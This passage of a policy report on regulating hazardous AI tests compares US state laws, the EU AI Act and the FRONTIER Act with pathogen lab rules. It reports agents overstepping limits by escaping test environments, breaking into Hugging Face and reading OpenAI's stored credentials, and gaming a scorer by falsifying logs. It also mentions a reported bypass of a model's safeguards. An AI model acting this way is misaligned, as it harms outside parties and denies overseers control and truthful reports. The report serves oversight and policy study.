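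They also say that this kind of investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Inspectors will probably have to rely on AI too, but they could reduce the risk by using a model from a different developer and reading a random sample of the records themselves.

METR wants future investigators to have more access than it had at OpenAI. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants outsiders investigating the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

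Relying on invitations for access can also affect what outside investigators write. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say that while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they were conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, because they would not need an invitation.

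## How much of such a regime do existing and proposed AI laws provide?

No AI law in the United States gives government inspectors the right to enter a company's test environment or requires anyone to get permission for a hazardous test. State laws in California, New York and Illinois on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national register, outside audits and an emergency power to halt work.

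| Part of the select agent programme | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Companies, in New York | Models above a computing threshold | Companies |
| Approval before hazardous work | None | None | None |
| Government checks on staff | None | None | None |
| Inspection | Private audits, in Illinois from 2028 | Officials can evaluate models and interview staff | Yearly private audits, plus licensed reviewers at the very largest developers |
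| Incident reports | Mostly for events that cause serious harm | Serious incidents | Within 72 hours, including some events without harm |
| Power to suspend | None | Officials can restrict a model's access to the market | The Commerce Secretary can halt work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

### What the three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect at the start of 2027.

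New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation, and its law also protects whistleblowers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits do not begin until 2028.

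Select agent laboratories also write their own safety plans, but officials check those plans. Under the state laws, a developer publishes its framework without needing government approval. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find broken promises but may not address a danger that the framework leaves out.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack within a day of discovering it, but it may not have had to tell the government anything. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the facts known in July with the three state laws' identical definition of a critical safety incident. Only California's law was in force at the time.

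Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of the harms they list. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category concerns models that deceive their developers, and an incident must satisfy every element of it:

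| Element | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | What has emerged since |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable. The agents got round their restrictions, but may simply have used every available means to finish the task | Agents falsified logs in at least 96 records, apparently to fool the automatic scorer |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably met. The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, and nobody had planned for an attack on a real company | Agents had also reached the internet during training |
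| The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt | Agents also read hundreds of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for a security tool |

The later evidence makes the deception element easier to prove, since falsifying a log is hard to describe as anything but deception. It helps much less with the last element, because a lawyer could still reasonably argue that stealing a benchmark answer is very different from causing 50 deaths. Anthropic's incidents would probably not meet the deception element, because there is little sign that its models were trying to deceive Anthropic.

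Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to this kind of definition. It requires a report only after someone has determined that a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but officials need the information in the report to make that judgment. Even when an incident is reportable, the report has to include little more than a date and a brief summary. Officials would not learn from these how the test environment was built or whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings.

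The rule for pathogens avoids this problem because a laboratory must report any release past the primary barrier, even if nobody falls ill. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report whenever a model under test reaches a system outside its test environment without permission.

That rule would have applied to OpenAI long before the attack. A team there noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May. Even with California's 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. The trigger for reporting therefore matters more than the deadline in this case. The report would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood it and could ask questions, and Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit in a state agency with limited authority. Some state laws also limit the agency's ability to share companies' assessments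 of their internal use of AI.

A boundary rule would also produce many trivial reports, as the select agent programme's does. It would not work for AISI's tests, because the models had permission to be online, so the law would also need to cover unauthorised actions against outsiders. To limit the workload, Arnold and Llerena would ask for very little in most reports and keep the demanding requirements for the worst events. They also favour periodic reports on unreleased models, and think that many events like the Hugging Face attack could have more relaxed deadlines. Relaxed deadlines may be fine once an attack is over, but they would be a mistake for early warnings like OpenAI's, because a quarterly report could easily have arrived after the break-in.

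### Does the EU AI Act cover tests?

EU rules require a developer to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and to assess and reduce the serious risks the model poses. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but Meta has not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

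The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the Commission can interview companies' staff during investigations, has created a confidential channel for whistleblowers and is adding 38 people to its AI Office. These powers go well beyond anything in the state laws, but they are for investigating suspected failures, and the Act does not provide for routine visits to test environments.

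In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Its security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which a containment inspector would also want to know.

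Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people who told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The European Commission will have to address the EU AI Act's research exemption before it can fine anyone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test.

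Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. Lawyers who read these provisions as exempting testing think the Commission has no case, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Their argument is especially strong for OpenAI's unreleased research model.

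According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. On this reading, a company that sells powerful models in Europe would have a continuing duty to manage the dangers of building and testing them.

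The Act also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a paper on medical AI, explains how a project can cross from exempt development into real-world testing. An agent attacking Hugging Face's servers is certainly acting outside the simulation, but neither company meant to test anything in the real world, and it would be odd to treat an accident as a test. A separate exemption for scientific research is unlikely to help the companies much, because it applies only if research is the sole purpose.

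The Commission's argument seems reasonable for a model that is on sale or about to be, but weak for a research model that will never be sold. If the courts took the same view, the Act would not cover the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have an argument based on timing, because their known incidents took place before the enforcement powers began, although the underlying duties had applied for about a year.

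### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers, and each tier has all the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report on each new model it releases, and report critical safety incidents |
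| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Register, publish a framework, hire an auditor every year and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a government-licensed firm to assess its safety continuously |

The spending test is useful because a company can train a dangerous model before it has much to sell. But officials could raise these thresholds and not lower them. If better methods reduced the computing power needed to build an equally capable model, the bill would gradually cover fewer of the models it was written for.

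Under the bill's register, a large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file and payment of a fee. This differs from a licence because the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a statement that is complete and true. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its models, tests or test environments. An official who looked up OpenAI in such a register in June 2026 would not have learned that it was running tens of thousands of hacking agents.

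**Audits.** The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework and whether senior staff had the authority to make employees and contractors follow it. Those staff would be somewhat like a laboratory's responsible official. The framework has to cover model weight security and incident response, but the bill does not specifically require it to cover test containment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to add language on containment.

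The licensed firms are the closest thing in the bill to inspectors. They would have a right to see a very large developer's records, systems and staff, and would report to the government at least every six months. Their work would cover internal use as well as released models. The developer would choose and pay the firm, which would tempt the firm to be lenient. To counter this, the government would have to revoke a firm's licence if the models it verified proved inadequately protected, unless the firm had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy.

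Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this design because it avoids writing technical standards into law and can adapt as practice changes. But the Institute for Security and Technology objected to a similar plan from OpenAI on the grounds that the assessment methods do not yet exist, and the same objection applies here. The FRONTIER Act has each firm propose its own methods when it applies for a licence, which is flexible but might lead to several firms being licensed with equally untested methods.

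It would also be slow. If officials took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules and then licensed a firm immediately, very large developers could still wait another year to hire one, for a total of about 18 months.

The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. It keeps the state laws' four categories of incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt.

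The Hugging Face attack would very probably count as loss of control. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the bill does not define the term. Anthropic could argue that its models were carrying out the hacking tasks it had given them, on a connection it did not know was open. A rule based on whether the model had reached an outside system would avoid this dispute.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

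Of the American laws and bills described here, only this bill includes a power to stop a test that comes near the select agent programme's. But it defines a catastrophic risk with the same figures as the state laws, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be imminent but the disaster need not be, which may make the standard easier to meet than it first appears. Even so, CDC did not have to show that 50 people might die before it closed the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick over an unreliable wastewater treatment system. An official who learned on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service would have found it hard to justify an order under the bill.

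**Investigation.** The bill gives officials no power to enter a test site, subpoena documents or question employees. They could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment after an incident, and could read the licensed firm's full report and its supporting material. That would be a real improvement on relying on a company's blog post, but it would not apply to smaller developers, and officials would depend on what the firm had thought to examine. The bill also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but does not protect employees who are fired for doing so.

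*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the Act for creating a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write the rules, license the firms and read the reports without providing any budget beyond fees to cover the cost of the register. The select agent programme was short of staff even with 62 inspector posts in 2017.

### The bill's prospects and its effect on the states

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the House sent it to two committees. Eleven other AI-related bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

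If passed, the bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill sets no time limit on overriding state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden them for only three years unless Congress renewed the override, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

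Replacing three laws with one makes sense for companies, and the federal definition of an incident is better than the states'. But the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while officials would have up to 180 days to set up the federal reporting system and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. States might therefore be unable to enforce their rules for several months before the federal ones begin. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

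### Proposals that go further

The FRONTIER Act does not require the government to approve a model or a test. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says that the programme would last up to seven years unless Congress renewed it, and would examine harms including lost jobs and eroded civil liberties. But the bill regulates release, so developers could still run any test they liked beforehand, and the department would run hazardous tests of its own.

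Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

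Two of these ideas would fill gaps in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators inside companies could serve as resident inspectors, and a power to block training would let officials act before a dangerous model existed. The waiting period could also give inspectors time to check whether a test environment approved for one model was good enough for the next.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic does have an advantage, because it already gives METR's staff access to its offices and systems and would have less to change than its rivals. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but it does not show that resident evaluators are a bad idea. A spending threshold could spare small companies the cost.

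Other critics distrust Anthropic for the opposite reason. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, according to The Next Web. The statement's organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The case for putting such a promise into law is stronger if a company can abandon it when competition makes it hard to keep.

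The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) makes a more modest proposal for a central registry of incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI, with an agreed way of classifying them. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an automated laboratory starting a dangerous experiment that someone stops in time. The registry would build on the select agent programme's existing reporting system but include more organisations, because GovAI expects hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories to take on more ambitious work with AI.

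GovAI also wants physical containment standards for automated laboratories that specify when an experiment must stop for review. These proposals would not have covered the 2026 hacking tests, which involved no biology. But the state laws leave out near misses, and OpenAI had several before the attack. A similar registry for AI testing could start with voluntary reports.

### The missing parts

The easiest gap to fill is the lack of a standard for containing tests. The FRONTIER Act would have officials set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, and those requirements could probably include sealed test environments, live monitoring and a rule for stopping a test after an alert. Officials wouldn't need another Act of Congress to add these, although Subramanyam's amendment would make it harder for them to leave containment out.

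A register of hazardous tests would need new legislation. New York's register will list companies and the Commission's lists models, but neither would show that a company was about to give an unreleased model a hacking task with its safeguards off. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on the risks of internal use roughly every three months, which is too infrequent for tests that change from week to week.

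These laws also mostly do not cover contractors and government testers. A contractor such as Irregular would not count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act if it only tested other companies' models. Giving a model to someone else mainly for evaluation would not trigger a public report, because the bill does not count that as deployment. An American equivalent of AISI would not have to report its own accidents under the bill, because only developers have that duty.

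No law or bill described here would require a company to get outside approval before restarting a test that had gone wrong. At OpenAI, that requirement might have mattered more than any other part of the pathogen model. An emergency order could impose it, but only if officials found out in time and could show a catastrophic risk. A narrower rule could apply automatically after any escape and end once someone independent had checked the repair.

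None of the existing or proposed laws requires government screening of staff either, but this is the least urgent omission. Screening might deter someone from stealing a model's weights, but it would not have prevented any of the known incidents in 2026.

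## Could the rules be enforced against those who resist, hide or move?

A developer could evade a register of hazardous tests by never filing an entry, moving the work out of reach, or filing one and then refusing to cooperate. The select agent programme has the most trouble with laboratories that never register.

### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration was clearing a cold storage room before his laboratory moved off the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. In 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him, he found 327 glass vials, six of which were labelled as smallpox. By international agreement, only one centre in the United States and one in Russia were supposed to have the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention grew live virus from two of the six vials.

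The labels suggested that the vials dated from between 1946 and 1964, but FDA (2016) could not establish who had made them or how they had got there. The regulator knew the campus well because it had a registered laboratory and a responsible official. But several laboratories shared the cold room, and no single person was responsible for its contents. The FDA had not made a complete inventory when the world eradicated smallpox in 1980, or when the select agent rules took effect in 2003. The scientist had used the room since 1992.

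The responsible official learned of the discovery five hours later, and a manager then carried the boxes to him by hand. The FDA later searched all its storage areas, including those where nobody expected to find anything dangerous. An AI law could require a similar search at the start, because developers may also overlook some of their test environments, as Anthropic did when it first searched its records.

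### The laboratory at Reedley

Jia Bei Zhu had more reason to hide. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that had stood empty for over a decade. Inside, she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. Some vials were labeled with the names of diseases such as HIV.

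The authorities were slow to act. The FBI closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials obtained an inspection warrant in March 2023. The CDC found no evidence of select agents, but it relied on labels and declined to test any samples, even though many vials had coded labels or none. Local officials also reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. Officials have since destroyed the material, so it can no longer be tested.

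The programme may have had no authority over the laboratory anyway, because it oversees only work with listed agents and Zhu's company had bought unlisted pathogens from reputable American laboratories. By early May 2026 a jury had convicted Zhu, but the convictions were for selling faulty COVID-19 tests and lying to the FDA. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, reports that the federal agencies concluded the pathogens came from a failed attempt to make the tests and did not endanger anyone. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if CDC had tested the vials. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that the August sentencing was postponed to allow a motion for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab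 in Reedley* (2026) reports another delay in October.

There was a clue before the garden hose. In mid-2022, a customer suing Zhu's company won a court-ordered inspection of its previous premises in Fresno, which found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and renamed it.

Some of the material later went to Las Vegas. In January 2026, a former cleaner told the authorities that she had seen laboratory equipment in the locked garage of a house there the previous April. She said that she and others fell ill after going in, though she could not establish the cause (Pezenik, *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house*, 2026). Investigators recovered 1,266 samples. Laboratories had tested 15 by the time of *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (SNCTC, 2026), a presentation by Nevada's counter-terrorism centre that listed only influenza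 A and B as results. The centre also complained that officials lacked clear authority to regulate or investigate such places. Reedley's city manager said that a Google records search would have connected the two sites (Fresno Bee, *A biolab was found in Vegas*, 2026).

These discoveries depended on an office move, a hose, a dissatisfied customer and a cleaner. Reedley also shows that finding a site has limited use unless an agency has the power to inspect it before anyone knows whether the rules apply. An AI regulator would need that power too. Its register should list owners as well as company names, so that a banned operator could not return under a new name.

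### What would reveal an unregistered AI test?

A hidden AI test leaves less physical evidence than a laboratory, so investigators would depend on records and people.

**Computing bills** can reveal the training of a large model much more easily than they can reveal a test. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A hacking test with 1,000 runs, each using eight chips for ten hours, would take 80,000 chip-hours and cost $160,000, or about a thousandth as much. An auditor would probably miss that sum in a large developer's accounts but might notice it in a small contractor's.

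**Cloud providers' records** show who rented which machines and how much data left them, but usually not what the customer was doing. They would be most useful after an attack, when investigators could use them to trace an internet address to a customer, and less useful for finding tests that a developer runs on its own machines. Some cloud companies have also invested in AI developers, which gives them a reason not to question those developers closely.

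Whistleblowers are probably the best source of information inside a large company, because a big test is hard to hide from the staff. Several teams at OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. But employees may own shares that would lose value if they spoke up, and protection from dismissal doesn't cover that loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. If the maximum AI fine were $1 million, a similar reward would be at most $300,000, which might not tempt a well-paid engineer.

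**Victims** can reveal only tests that have already gone wrong. They may not notice an attack or, like Hugging Face, may not know whose models carried it out.

A regulator could also require developers to name their contractors and contractors to name their clients, then check for contracts that only one side had reported. This would not catch a company that used no contractors. Overall, a large developer that repeatedly hid tests would run a real risk of exposure, but a small group working on rented machines could easily escape notice until it harmed someone.

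### Tests abroad and models that anyone can download

A company can move a test to another country in minutes, but moving its staff, investors and customers takes far longer. The law should therefore apply to the company that decides to run the test, wherever the servers are, and to any foreign subsidiary it controls. An American developer would then gain little by renting machines in Ireland. A foreign developer is harder to reach. The United States could bar it from selling its models there, as the EU can in Europe, but that threat would have little effect on a developer with no American customers.

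Open-weight models pose a more basic problem. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can download the model, remove its safeguards and set it a hacking task. Some people conclude that regulation cannot contain software at all. They can point to encryption, for which the US government required export licences in the 1990s. Encryption programs spread over the internet anyway, and the government had largely relaxed the controls by 2000. Abilities can also spread without the weights. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

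The main reply is that a few large companies own the most capable models. One talented programmer could write an encryption program, but training a leading AI model takes a huge amount of money and many specialists. The models known to have broken into outside systems during tests in 2026 all came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which have offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose by breaking the rules.

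This reply is persuasive for now, but its strength depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is a year, a register of tests gives everyone about that long to learn what a new level of ability can do and to repair vulnerable software. Registration achieves much less if the lag is a few weeks, but large developers would still need containment rules, because few others could run tens of thousands of agents at once.

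A regulator that tried to cover everyone who downloads a model could also do harm. For example, a broad rule about hacking tasks might have required Hugging Face to register before using a model on its own machines to analyse the attack.

### Could a company refuse to let inspectors in?

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, inspectors usually need consent or a warrant to enter the private areas of a business. The Supreme Court applied this to workplace safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). This warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant, because officials need only show that they chose the business under a neutral plan. They can apply without telling the company, so an inspection can still be a surprise.

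The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners cannot expect much privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, it set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit when, where and what officials may search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to add hotels to this category, which it said had only ever included four industries: liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle junkyards.

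AI development would probably not qualify in 2026, because it has few rules and most of them are new. A licensing law might eventually change that, especially if it covered only hazardous tests, but Congress would be unwise to count on that change. *Patel* also complicates remote inspection. The Court held that when police demand a hotel's guest records, the hotel must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Requiring a live feed of a company's network traffic is also a demand for records, so it would probably need a similar safeguard.

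The government could make consent to inspection a condition of a licence, although courts sometimes refuse to let it demand that people give up a constitutional right in return for a permit. A law letting inspectors seek a warrant at short notice would be safer. Courts already allow entry without a warrant in an emergency. Requiring warrants would therefore make inspection slower and more expensive, but would not prevent it. Officials in Reedley used a warrant to search a warehouse full of padlocked rooms.

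### Is a rule about models a rule about speech?

A developer might also argue that licensing a model violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The encryption disputes offer some support. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unlawful restraint on publication, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

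The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than for source code, because people cannot read billions of numbers as they read code. Courts have also let governments regulate what a program does even when its text counts as speech. The free-speech objection would be strongest against requiring a licence to publish weights, since officials could then stop a researcher from sharing work. It seems weak against requiring a company to seal a network before telling a model to attack something, because that would not stop anyone from publishing or reading anything. A confidential register of basic facts should also be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.

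### The order that cut off Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could act against a large AI company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. News reports described an order to cut off Fable 5, although the government had not directly ordered a shutdown.

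According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds:

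- A 2018 export control statute lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of the risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia.

Just Security notes that the department has fairly regularly used letters similar to this second type for semiconductor exports to China. But a chip physically leaves the country, whereas someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. The military-intelligence rule also concerns specific countries, while the order covered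 foreigners from every country.

The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer of the technology because users could extract it through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument, because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extraction as a release. No court decided the question. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case after access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

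On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to give federal authorities early access to new models for testing, and that it had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The formal order succeeded within hours, although its legal grounds were doubtful.

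This is strong evidence that Washington can make a leading developer stop selling a model, but the order did not cover testing. American employees could apparently have kept running hacking tests on both models. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). About two weeks after that limited release, while the government was controlling which customers could use the model, OpenAI's own test environment failed and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

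### Fines and suspensions

Most of the available fines are tiny for a large developer. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at annual revenue of $5 billion, or about $570,000 an hour. For a company of that size, the maximum penalties look like this:

| Penalty | Maximum | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules, per violation by an organisation | $870,549 | About an hour and a half |
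| California's law, per violation | $1 million | Under two hours |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of turnover, or $150 million | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, for breaking an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | About 18 hours for each day |

The chance of escaping detection weakens the deterrent further. If a regulator discovered one hidden test in ten, a $1 million fine would cost the company an average of $100,000 per test, less than the $160,000 computing bill in the earlier example. The EU's fine would average $15 million per test, far more than that bill. A fine based on turnover also grows with the company's revenue.

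Suspension can be far more expensive than a fine. If it delayed a product that earned $5 billion a year by one month, the company would lose over $400 million in sales. When Texas A&M was suspended, it lost months of research as well as paying a fine. But officials may hesitate to use such a severe penalty. Closing a large developer's whole testing operation could disrupt customers and security work, and the company would go to court.

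A better first step would be to suspend only the test environment that failed, which is limited enough for officials to do often. The order should also block release of the affected model until the tests are complete. Otherwise, a company could respond to a suspension by releasing the model untested.

### Who would enforce the rules?

The inspectors would need to understand computer networks and AI agents well enough to argue with the people who built them. Most federal civil servants on the standard scale earn less than $200,000 a year, and a leading AI company can offer several times that. Congress has allowed some financial regulators to set their own pay scales, and could do the same here. Even with higher pay, inspectors might still hope for a job at a company they inspect. Requiring them to wait before taking one would help, but would also put off some good candidates.

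One proposal is to enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI already has relevant expertise that a new agency would take years to build. But it belongs to a standards institute that does not normally regulate, and companies might share less with its testers if they could also punish the companies.

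CAISI would also have a conflict of interest if it inspected its own tests, as CDC did when it inspected its own laboratories. CAISI would still need inspections despite its expertise, as AISI's containment failure shows. Anthropic's promise of early access will probably lead to more government testing, so the problem could grow. CAISI could write the containment standards and test models, while a separate office inspected everyone, including CAISI.

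That office should also be separate from the Commerce Department's leadership. When the department issued the Fable 5 order, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but outsiders could not easily tell because the department gave Anthropic no detailed reasons. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would protect companies from political pressure and make it harder for them to dismiss a justified order as political.

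Even a capable agency can lose its powers. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required about 3,200 high-risk American chemical sites to assess their security, submit plans and admit federal inspectors. Congress had repeatedly extended the programme's temporary legal authority. In July 2023 the House voted almost unanimously to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. The Department of Homeland Security kept its inspectors and records, but it could no longer require a site to admit inspectors, fix a weakness or submit employees' names for checks against the terrorist watch list.

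The select agent programme's authority has no expiry date. Its inspections slowed during the 2025 funding lapse, but laboratories' legal duties continued. An expiry date for AI rules has some appeal, since it would force Congress to reconsider rules that might quickly become outdated. Congress could get much of that benefit by requiring a public review every two or three years and leaving the rules in force unless it voted to change them.

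## Would the benefits justify the costs?

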